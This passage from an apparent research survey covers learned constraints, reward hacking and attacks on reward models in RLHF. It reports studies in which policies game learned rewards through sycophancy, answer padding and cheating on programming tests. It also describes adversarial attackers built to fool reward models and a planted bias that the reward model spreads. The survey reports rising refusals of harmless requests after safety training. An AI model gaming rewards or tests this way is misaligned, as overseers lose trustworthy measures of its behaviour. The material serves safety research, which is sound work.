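The maze experiment used a more flexible constraint, a neural network. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal on the right-hand side, and the demonstrators always went round the walls. When Kim and colleagues trained the constraint on demonstrations of one task, it learned false walls in places the demonstrators had no reason to visit, and these walls would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate constraints and taking their average or maximum also failed.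 A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

With the pooled data, the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after one round, but the classifier took many more rounds to map the walls correctly.

The false walls arise because the constraint player gains by forbidding anything the policy does that the demonstrators don't, whether or not it is harmful. The robots' automatic negative labels caused the same problem. More tasks help because demonstrators with different goals go to different places.

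Under Kim and colleagues' condition, learning the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must restrict each of those policies. A grid of 100 squares with four moves in each would need 400. They also prove a weaker result, that with enough tasks to learn from, policies for new tasks drawn from the same source are on average nearly as safe and successful as the experts. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the episode length.

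### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with ideal data, the learned constraint may not be the rule the demonstrators had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that it marks every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. (Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube.) A good driver never hits a tree or gets into a position where hitting one is certain. Neither situation appears in the demonstrations, so the program can't tell them apart.

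The proof starts by showing that the two rules allow the same best policies. A policy that never fails can't pass through a state that leads inevitably to failure, and a policy that avoids all such states avoids the failures among them. Qadri and colleagues then consider an ideal first round. There is no constraint yet, and the policy earns a bonus for varied behaviour, so it visits every state. The expert earns the same bonus and visits every state from which it can stay safe. The best classifier for telling the two apart outputs

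log(policy's share of visits / expert's share of visits).

This is infinite where the expert never goes, which is exactly the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. One could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. The program learned a forbidden region for each car from roughly 200 pairs of start and goal, and each region resembled the one they had computed directly. The region for the less agile car was larger, since that car has to start avoiding the obstacle sooner. They attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations barely covered.

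The learned constraint therefore depends on what the demonstrator is able to do, which matters if another agent uses it. Suppose a lorry needs 40 metres to stop before an occupied crossing, and a bicycle needs 5. A constraint learned from lorry drivers forbids going at full speed 30 metres from the crossing, even though a bicycle could still stop in time. A constraint learned from cyclists would allow a lorry to go at full speed at that distance, but this is less serious than it sounds because the lorry's policy is trained over whole episodes and can learn to brake early enough to stop before the crossing.

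Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. A constraint transfers well if the demonstrator was so agile that only the failures themselves were unavoidable. If the demonstrator was only moderately agile, the constraint is too cautious for both more agile and less agile agents. They derive this from theory, not from experiments. Something similar could happen with social norms. A clerk who can't end an awkward conversation politely will avoid starting one, and a classifier trained on that clerk's behaviour might forbid the conversation itself.

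An expert's habits can also end up in the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label simulated runs, then trains a safety filter on those labels. The method compares the expert with a reference controller that ignores safety. If the expert departs from that controller for any reason other than safety, the method treats the states the expert avoided as unsafe. When the experts departed from it only for safety, the filters performed about as well as filters trained on true labels across four simulated systems.

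### Rewards that cannot be hacked

The results so far concern particular policies. A guarantee that raising the learned score never lowers the true score would be more reassuring. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a guarantee is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

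Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is truly worth 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This omission is harmless as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Cleaning the kitchen makes up for at most one missed room, so one score may tie two plans that the other ranks, but the two scores never rank plans in opposite orders. They can do so if the reward counts only the attic, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is truly worth twice as much.

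The harmless case stops being harmless if policies can choose actions at random. One policy might clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The robot's reward gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the two scores rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, if policies may choose at random in any proportion, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum over the states and actions it visits. If two reward functions weight these differently, some mixture of policies will score better than another policy under one function and worse under the other. The result still holds among policies that score close to the best possible.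 But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions whose rankings partly differ.

This theorem applies to the learned score r − λp and a true score that replaces p with the real violations. Unless the two scores rank every policy identically, some policy change that raises the learned score will lower the true one. Training a real classifier on a finite number of counterexamples is unlikely to produce identical rankings. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that every improvement in the learned score is safe.

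This result doesn't rule out a safe final policy. The delivery robot's last learned score is hackable because it ranks the footpath below the main road when the true order is the reverse, yet the policy that scores highest on it commits no violation. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never come near the pair of policies on which the learned and true scores disagree, or the disagreement may be too small to matter. Their proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

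*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to satisfy. It considers a learned reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a known base policy. Hacking occurs when training on the learned reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a theorem that rules out hacking in this sense for its repaired rewards. Kim and colleagues' theorem makes a similar comparison, with the demonstrators as the base. Such a guarantee is achievable, but it only limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the base policy, so if the demonstrators sometimes snatch a customer's form, the trained clerk may do so just as often.

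## What should be carried over from one round to the next?

At the end of a round, engineers have new labels, a retrained classifier and a trained policy, and they must decide what to use in the next round. The convergence proofs show that classifiers can't cycle if each one fits all earlier counterexamples. The clerk's classifiers cycled when each learned only from the latest violation. The proofs don't establish whether older classifiers are worth keeping, or whether to restart the policy's training.

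Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options on reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model learned from people's choices. In the iterated version, engineers repeat the whole process with fresh answers.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In this experiment, a language model with 410 million parameters learned to follow general instructions. It trained against reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, while a fixed model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. Each round had three steps:

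1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them.
2. A new reward model, always built from the same base model, learned from those choices, with or without the choices from earlier rounds.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They penalised KL divergence with a weight of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, which barely constrained the policy.

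In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence, summed over a whole answer, passed about 200, and it fell below zero. For an answer of the maximum length, 256 tokens (word pieces), that is about 0.8 per token. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold reward even at such divergences. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

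Average scores don't show all of the remaining mismatch between the reward model and the gold model. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of the two models' scores, the mismatch shrank early in training and grew again at high KL divergence in every round. A few badly overrated answers can cause such a mismatch without moving the average much, and a norm classifier's loopholes may be equally rare. The policies tested were also ordinary task policies, and a dedicated attacker would probably have exposed more errors.

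### Old labels

Reward models trained on labels from every round produced the highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of this advantage came from having more data. By the fourth round the pooled set held about 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 for a reward model trained only on the latest batch. Wolf and colleagues also tried a constant-size set drawn from all the rounds, which helps separate the effect of keeping old labels from the effect of having more of them. It did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. The number of labels therefore seems to have mattered more than keeping old ones, so the study is weaker evidence for retaining old mistakes than its main result suggests.

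A norm classifier probably needs its old labels more. Each batch of general comparisons teaches much the same lesson about good answers, so a new batch can largely replace an old one. But a clerk that has stopped snatching forms supplies no new examples of snatching. Suppose each round yields 1,000 labelled states, including 20 examples of one new kind of violation. After four rounds, the training sets would contain:

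| Labels kept | Total | Examples of the newest violation | Examples of each older violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 4,000 | 20 | 20 |
| A quarter of each round | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

Engineers who can't train on everything could keep all 80 violations and only a sample of the acceptable cases. In a set of 1,000, violations would then make up 8% of the labels instead of 2%. That would tend to raise the classifier's estimates everywhere, so the penalty weight and the cutoff would need adjusting. Acceptable cases that resemble violations, such as the delivery robot's footpath, should be dropped last.

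*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from memory in a small simulation. A policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the true score peaked at one of them. A small neural network learned the score from five new samples per round, over 4,000 rounds. Increasing the network's memory from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably stop the policy from ending up far from the peak, but with the full history the policy came close to it. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units also largely removed the failure, even with a memory of 50 samples, so a lack of old data was not the only cause.

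Other methods routinely pool their labels across rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online RLHF with a preference dataset that grows every round. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that learns a correction from all preferences so far. The method adds each new correction to the original hand-written reward, not to the last repaired one, so a mistaken correction need not persist.

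*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead reuses one fixed set of labels and repeatedly adjusts the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's outputs. This saves labelling, but it can't supply labels for a kind of violation that nobody has seen yet.

Pooling can still go wrong if one round adds too many near-identical cases, as Bukharin and colleagues suspected of their attacks.

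### Old classifiers

Engineers could also keep the earlier classifiers themselves. Wolf and colleagues compared the latest reward model alone with three ways of combining all the models: taking their average score, taking their lowest score, and using a single model made by averaging their weights. With 70 million parameters, the combinations did not consistently do better than the latest model. With 160 million, the average score and the lowest score improved most, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from pooled labels. Both scoring methods require running every old model on every output, while averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

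For a norm classifier, the worst case is the highest violation estimate from any of the classifiers, and using it fixes a weakness of averaging. In the clerk example, averaging three classifiers' estimates left snatching with the best score, 7. Using the highest estimate, 0.9, lowers that score to 1.

But using the highest estimate also preserves every false alarm. One new label was enough to make the delivery robot take the permitted footpath. If the robot also had to satisfy the previous classifier, the footpath's estimate would stay at 0.60 no matter how many labels were added, and the robot would go back to the main road.

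Pooling the labels and using only the latest classifier therefore looks like the better default. The old classifiers could still help choose which cases to label. If an old classifier flags a case and the new one passes it, retraining has either corrected a false alarm or made the new one miss a violation, and a person can label the case to find out which happened.

### Old policies

Wolf and colleagues tried three starting points for the policy: the original model, the policy from the end of the previous round, and a blend of the two approaches. The blend sets the weights of the next starting policy to

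(1 − η) × previous starting policy + η × previous trained policy.

With η at 0 the policy always restarts from the original, and with η at 1 it simply continues.

Restarting was the most robust method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth, although the reward models had been retrained. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since long training concentrates a policy on a few outputs. A better reward model can't reinforce good answers that the policy no longer produces. The blend improved from round to round on average, but its worst runs did not recover, and it still performed worse than restarting.

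The comparison has two weaknesses. By the end of the fourth round, a continuing policy had trained for 24,000 steps and a restarted one for only 6,000. The continuing policy was also paired with sampled labels, not with the full pool.

At a larger scale, continuing to train the same models instead of restarting them can work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters, using a larger model to simulate people's choices. Their "periodic" method restarts both the policy and the reward model after every 25,600 choices and trains them on all choices so far. Their "online" method updates both models after every 64 choices and never restarts them. Both methods did much better than training on choices between the original model's answers.

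Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal, which for each answer is

P − ½ + ε

where P is the reward model's estimate that the answer would beat its rival and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, an answer that exactly matches its rival gets no reinforcement; with it, the answer gets a little. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or slowing its learning also avoided the deterioration, but at a cost in performance.

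The length of a round probably explains much of the difference. The policies in the smaller experiment trained for 6,000 steps before anyone corrected the reward model, which was long enough for them to collapse. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* also never restarts its policy, but it looks for a new penalty every five steps. In clinical counselling, it ended with a benchmark score of 3.84, compared with 3.39 for training on the reward model alone. It also drops a penalty when a sample of outputs no longer triggers it. This suits a system that can quickly write the penalty again, but not violations that are rare and costly to label.

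Restarting the policy also tests the classifier. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) warn in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can look good on the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. Restarting is therefore the safer choice for a norm classifier with long rounds. The main drawback is that each new policy has to learn to avoid violations again, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be with real customers.

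The old policy may still be useful for finding loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a policy trained against realistic regulations kept adapting after each exploit was closed. On two unfamiliar sets of rules with planted loopholes, its best version had recall more than 15 percentage points higher than that of policies trained directly on those sets. Engineers could keep such a policy to collect counterexamples while they restart the one they intend to use.

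### Larger models and stubborn errors

Pooling and restarting do not guarantee quick progress. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, used both for five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model. They had first trained the model so that, for some prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. The judge, GPT-4.1, did not favour the word itself, but it chose the better answers, so the reward model learned to favour the word. In the first round, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

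Each later round added comparisons on 2,560 new prompts. The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. The increase was largely suppressed only in the fifth round, when answer quality also improved more slowly. The labels caused the delay because a trained policy used the word in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained it and the choice between them provided no information about the word. In a separate test, averaging the weights of several reward models did not prevent the problem either.

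Norm labels should work better here, because a labeller can mark each output as a violation or as acceptable without comparing it with another. If using the word were a violation, the first trained policy would supply hundreds of clear counterexamples. The experiment is still a reason not to stop as soon as progress stalls, since engineers who stopped after the third round would have missed the improvement in the fourth and fifth. The flattening that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a norm classifier needs. That number probably depends on how many loopholes the classifier has and how many each round exposes.

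The largest test of retraining was less encouraging. *Evolving Penalties* reports retraining the reward model for a 35-billion-parameter counselling model, adding about 15,000 pairs that showed known exploits to about 30,000 original pairs. Accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a policy was trained against the new reward model, the policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. However, this was only one retraining, and people did not label the added pairs. The old reward model already scored the preferred answers in those pairs highly, so some of its errors may have passed to the new one.

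Gauthier and colleagues attribute this pursuit to ordinary training, which ignores how the policy's outputs affect later rewards. Those outputs become the reward model's next training data, so an overrated output is likely to lose its high score after retraining. A policy that looked ahead would discount such outputs. An ordinarily trained policy does not, and by the time the reward model has corrected one error, the policy has moved on to another.

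Their remedy carries over one more thing, the previous reward model's score. In its simplest form, the policy trains on

current score + γ × (current score − previous score)

so an output that has just lost score in retraining loses even more. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, a version of this for pairwise comparisons won 54.6% of the decided comparisons against standard training, with 374 of 817 tied. A version that used the true preferences won 63.2%.

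The same rule would exaggerate whatever a norm classifier's last retraining changed, including any mistakes it introduced. Retraining the delivery robot's classifier on the cemetery raised its estimate for the permitted footpath from 0.40 to 0.60. With γ at 1, the rule would treat that estimate as 0.80 and lower the footpath's score from 1.0 to −1.0.

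## How much robustness do reward models gain from a dedicated attacker?

A dedicated attacker exposes a reward model's errors far more reliably than an over-trained policy does. Bukharin and colleagues also measured how much it helps to retrain the reward model on those errors, and they call the combination of attack and retraining Adv-RM. Policies trained on the retrained reward models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary reward models, but their best results were only slightly higher.

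### How Adv-RM works

As before, R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from a second one. Bukharin and colleagues scale both so that scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt, T is the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses. The attacker's full reward is

R₁ − κR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

Here κ is again between 8 and 12, and C, set at 25, is the penalty for falling below the threshold. With T at 0, some invented responses would earn the attacker the following rewards:

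| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Reward if κ = 10 | Reward if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Good answer that R₁ overrates | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Bad answer that fools only R₁ | 1 | −3 | 31 | 4 |
| Bad answer that fools both | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Bad answer that fools neither | −3 | −3 | −28 | −28 |

With κ at 1, the attacker does best by writing a good answer that the two models rate differently, which is useless as a counterexample. With κ at 10, it does best by writing a bad answer that R₁ scores highly. In a simulation with a gold reward, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

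One round then goes as follows:

1. Train the attacker and collect the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response if R₁ > T and its disagreement, R₁ − κR₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair it with an ordinary response to the same prompt that R₁ scores above average, and mark the ordinary response as the preferred one.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
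5. Train an attacker against the new reward model.

If disagreement among ordinary responses followed a bell curve, only about one in 40 would pass the filter in step 2. Without the filter, the success rate in the simulation fell from 93% to 73%.

Nobody checks the labels in step 3, so the method relies on disagreement indicating low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this against the gold reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Extreme disagreement can therefore replace a human label in this setting, but small disagreements are mostly noise.

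### What the attacks and the retraining achieved

Human judges confirmed most of the attacks on the three large reward models, but language models were less reliable judges. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks fooled the language model judges as well as the reward models. Anyone who used Llama 405B to label counterexamples would probably have thrown away most of the real ones.

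The retraining experiments did not include those three models, however. They used reward models and policies with 8 billion parameters, so we don't know how much a large reward model would gain.

Adv-RM mainly improved stability. With real preference data, policies trained on the new reward models went longer before getting worse than those from any other method tested. In the simulation, the best policy was only a little better than the best one from ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adv-RM therefore adds little for an engineer who can stop training when the policy is at its best. It is more useful when the engineer can't tell that a decline is coming, as is usual when violations are rare and there is no gold reward.

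One rival method achieves some of the stability without an attacker, by adding comparisons with randomly chosen responses to other prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found it a strong competitor, though Adv-RM was still clearly more stable.

Most of the added compute goes to training the attacker. An ordinary run takes 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Training an attacker takes as much compute as training a policy, so each round of attack and retraining adds another 224 GPU-hours, and two rounds bring the total to 672. Rounds after the second brought minimal gains.

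### What it means that the attack stopped working

The loop ended after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded, but that result applies only to the kind of attacker that produced the training data. This attacker misses errors that both reward models share because, as the table above shows, a bad answer that both score highly receives −9, the same as a good answer. The attack could therefore stop succeeding while many such errors remained.

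Shared errors are probably common. In the simulation, R₁ and R₂ were trained on the same preference data and differed only in the random order of the examples, so a bias in the data could easily have affected both. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation. In the runs with real preference data, DeepSeek-R1 judged whether attacks still worked, but it had missed some attacks that people recognised.

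Other attackers may also try kinds of text that this one doesn't. Adv-RM's attacker mostly produces ordinary, readable text, whereas *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that meaningless text got high scores from leading reward models.

The errors Adv-RM finds are specific to one reward model. Its attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is expected, since Adv-RM searches for responses that only one model overrates, so engineers who switch reward models probably can't rely on the old counterexamples.

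### Other ways to find and repair errors

Later methods find their counterexamples in other ways. Beigi and colleagues use the contest between a Hacker and an Auditor described earlier. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search using the reward model's own scores instead of an attacker. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* edits existing text. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, write harmful requests that test the policy and the reward model together.

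| Method | Source of counterexamples | Why they count as errors | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Attacker policy | A second reward model gives a very low score | Reward model |
| Beigi and colleagues | Hacker policy | High score, but unusual activations in the reward model | A separate detector cuts the reward |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Search guided by the reward model | The score contradicts the type of response the writing policy was trained to produce | Reward model |
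| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness* | Edits and insertions | An edit that adds nothing should not raise the score | Reward model |
| Liang and colleagues | Harmful requests and responses | The writer intended harm, or a judge model found it | Reward model, then policy |

#### A detector that cuts the reward

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and use the frozen Auditor to cut the reward of a fresh policy, which trains on

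R × (1 − p)^γ

where R is the reward model's score, p is the Auditor's estimate that the response is an exploit, and γ is 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the reward model gave good ones an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The Auditor's average for 1 − p was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. Squaring those averages gives about 0.79 and 0.04, so an exploit loses nearly all its reward.

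The experiments tested three bad behaviors: dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees (called sycophancy here), padding answers, and cheating on the tests in programming tasks.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Test cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padding | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Test cheating | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
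| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Each Auditor works best on the habit it was trained on. The model already had a sycophancy rate of 36.2% before reinforcement learning, so little of the sycophancy that reinforcement learning added remains. Protection carries over well between sycophancy and padding, but only partly to or from test cheating. If the same is true of norms, a classifier that covers both rudeness and theft will need counterexamples of each.

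Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model itself on the Hacker's responses, but this left test cheating 13.9 percentage points higher than the Auditor did. They attribute the difference to the Auditor acting throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually get round a one-time repair. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, so it is just as fixed a target. It is more likely that the Auditor did better because it had faced a changing Hacker many times, or because the reward model's activations contain information that its score does not.

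The Auditor also needs to train partly on old exploits. It stores up to 1,000 from earlier in the contest, and cutting this limit to 250 raised test cheating by about 7 points. More pressure from the Hacker isn't always better. Doubling the weight on evading the Auditor lowered sycophancy by only 1.5 points, while helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9.

The Auditor's accuracy is unclear. On the three habits, it ranked a random good response above a random exploit 79% to 84% of the time. Elsewhere, Beigi and colleagues report error rates of 4% to 9% for both kinds of mistake, which would imply a ranking accuracy of at least 85%. The two sets of figures must come from different tests, and the Auditor may well face the harder one while a policy is training.

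#### A search guided by the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang look for errors in both directions. To find good responses with unfairly low scores, they take a policy trained to write good responses and choose each word from its five most likely continuations (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). They pick the one with the lowest value of

r − α log π

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π is the policy's probability for the continuation, and α sets how much fluency matters. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely continuations when α is positive.) To find bad responses with high scores, they take a policy trained on reversed preferences and choose continuations that raise the score instead.

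They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best. A new good response counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad response counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one. They add the corrected pairs to the training data, which enlarges it by about 10%, and train a new reward model on the whole set.

The tests changed responses in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as misspelling harmful words or adding padding. Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by an average of 35% to 45% across two datasets and different reward models. Accuracy on unchanged responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so drops this small could be due to chance.

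The paper's most useful result for repeated retraining is that fine-tuning the old reward model on the new pairs alone failed. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than chance, and a penalty that kept the model's internal activations close to their old values raised it only to 52.3%. Retraining therefore has to mix the counterexamples with the original data.

The labels are less reliable than they look, because some of the "good" responses are garbled refusals full of misspellings. Marking these as preferred teaches the reward model to overlook bad writing, whereas Adv-RM uses garbled text to teach the model to penalize it. Pathmanathan and Huang answer that fluency should come from the starting policy. This seems reasonable while the trained policy stays close to the starting policy, but less so if it drifts.

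#### Training on edited text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness* needs no trained attacker because it uses a predefined set of edits. It swaps characters and words, inserts unrelated sentences, and slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the model. For most of these edits, training adds a penalty whenever the edited text outscores the original.

In the tests, an attack program could make up to 512 successive edits to a response that people had rejected, and it succeeded if the edited response outscored the one they had chosen. Training the reward model on all the kinds of edit together lowered the success rate from 93% to 63% for simple character and word edits, and from 95% to 65% for token swaps chosen using the model's gradients. When another language model suggested the swaps, the rate fell only from 99% to 97%, although the average number of edits rose from 49 to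 83. The training also reduced how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a chosen response raised its score, from 2.3% of the time to 0.03%.

Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Training only on inserted sentences made that attack almost completely ineffective, but the other three attacks still succeeded at least 85% of the time. This is a good reason to train against several kinds of attack, and to be suspicious when the only attack that has stopped working is the one used in training.

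The benefit for policies was modest. In comparisons by a judge model, policies trained with the more robust reward models won about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. They also stayed closer to their starting point.

#### When the policy and the reward model fail together

Liang and colleagues study failures of the whole system. A language model they call the Safety Mentor builds a harmful request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, a supposed forensics expert might ask for a realistic deepfake to show a jury. The Mentor also writes one harmful and one safe response.

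The failures fall into three types. In type A, the reward model favours the Mentor's harmful response, but the policy would not have written one itself. In types B and C, the policy does write something harmful, which the reward model scores low in type B and high in type C. For a norm classifier, types A and C would both be missed violations, but the policy currently commits only those in type C. In type B, the classifier already detects the violation, so the policy needs more training or a higher penalty.

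The method becomes more likely to reuse topics, personas, goals and tactics that have worked before. It then repairs the reward model with types A and C before training the policy on the requests behind types B and C, because the policy would otherwise learn from the faulty reward model.

Liang and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. After they repaired only the policy, using 3,000 of their requests, 86% of its responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench were completely safe. When they repaired both models, the figure was 91% with 2,000 examples and 95% with 4,000. Repairing the reward model therefore seems to improve safety in a way that more examples for the policy do not. The full procedure took about 13 hours on eight GPUs.

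In a second search, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. As with Adv-RM, this is mainly evidence of robustness to the method that found the first failures, although the repaired system also did well on outside tests. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as mostly ambiguous cases and argue that removing them would make the policy refuse too much, but they don't report trying it.

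Refusals of harmless requests can easily rise. The training data include harmless requests that look harmful, but the final policy still wrongly refused 10% of such requests in a separate test, up from 7% before the repair. When trained without those examples, it refused 19%. The reward model had a milder version of the same trade-off. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on a difficult set of harmful requests and fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless ones.

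### What carries over to norm classifiers

The idea of searching for errors directly carries over, but Adv-RM's training pairs don't carry over unchanged. A reward model trained on preferences learns from each pair by reducing

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 3 to the score of every response to a prompt would change nothing.

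A norm classifier needs an absolute scale because its estimate p is weighed against the task reward in r − λp. In the post-office example, waiting for a form had a p of 0.05 and snatching it with a friendly greeting had a p of 0.20. The classifier already ranks the two actions as a preference pair favoring waiting would require, yet the clerk still snatches the form. The classifier needs to learn that the friendly snatch is a violation, with a p close to 1.

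Collecting examples in pairs would still be sensible. Each attack in Adv-RM comes with an ordinary response to the same prompt. For a norm classifier, engineers could label the two separately, the attack as a violation and the ordinary response as acceptable. That would supply the acceptable examples that the basic loop leaves out. They would have to check the ordinary response, though, since it might break the norm too.

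The Auditor's gate could also work with a norm classifier, by multiplying the task reward by (1 − p)^γ. The designer would still have to decide how heavily to penalize violations, by choosing γ. With γ at 2, waiting would earn 6 × 0.95² = 5.4 and the friendly snatch 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so the clerk would still snatch. With γ at 4, waiting would earn 4.9 and the snatch 4.1, so the clerk would wait. Multiplying also has a drawback seen in the earlier post-office experiments, which is that approval can't make up for a missing task reward.

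#### Unusual behaviour is not always forbidden

Adv-RM can label responses without human review because a response that is far from ordinary writing and rated very low by a second model is usually bad. This shortcut is less reliable for norms. A delivery robot that takes an unfamiliar footpath may be doing nothing wrong, and two classifiers may disagree about the path because neither has seen one like it. Engineers who treated that disagreement as proof of a violation would add false alarms to the training data. Disagreement is still a good way to choose which cases a person should review.

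Checking the alleged fault separately would also help. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs written marking criteria, counts an attack as successful only if the response passes every criterion and an independent judge confirms a specific, serious defect. An attack that meets this standard is more like a missed violation than a surprising score is.

#### Long episodes

These methods mostly judge one response at a time, and Liang and colleagues limit theirs to a single exchange. But an agent's violation may span many steps. For example, a clerk could reveal a customer's address in five messages, each containing one harmless-looking piece. A classifier that reads the messages separately would pass all five, and attacking it with single messages would never expose the problem.

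Searching is also harder in an episode. A text attacker can write any response, but an attacker in a simulated post office has to reach each situation through its own actions. If a violation is possible only after 50 steps, every attempt takes 50 steps.

The closest experiment, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), is in mathematics. A generator rewrites one correct step of a solution, and a classifier labels the new step correct or incorrect. The generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the classifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the classifier's training data is correct steps, and the other half is steps written by current and past generators. This classifier resembles a norm classifier much more than a model that scores whole answers does, because it gives a yes-or-no verdict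 on each step given the steps before it.

Juneja and colleagues then used the classifier to guide other models through test problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier classifier. Plain averages across their five main benchmarks show a gain of 1.8 to 2.9 points over ReST-MCTS, a leading earlier method, depending on which model solved the problems. No policy trained against the finished classifier, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to loopholes. The labels also came from comparing each step with a reference solution, which doesn't exist for polite conversation.

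#### Quality and permission

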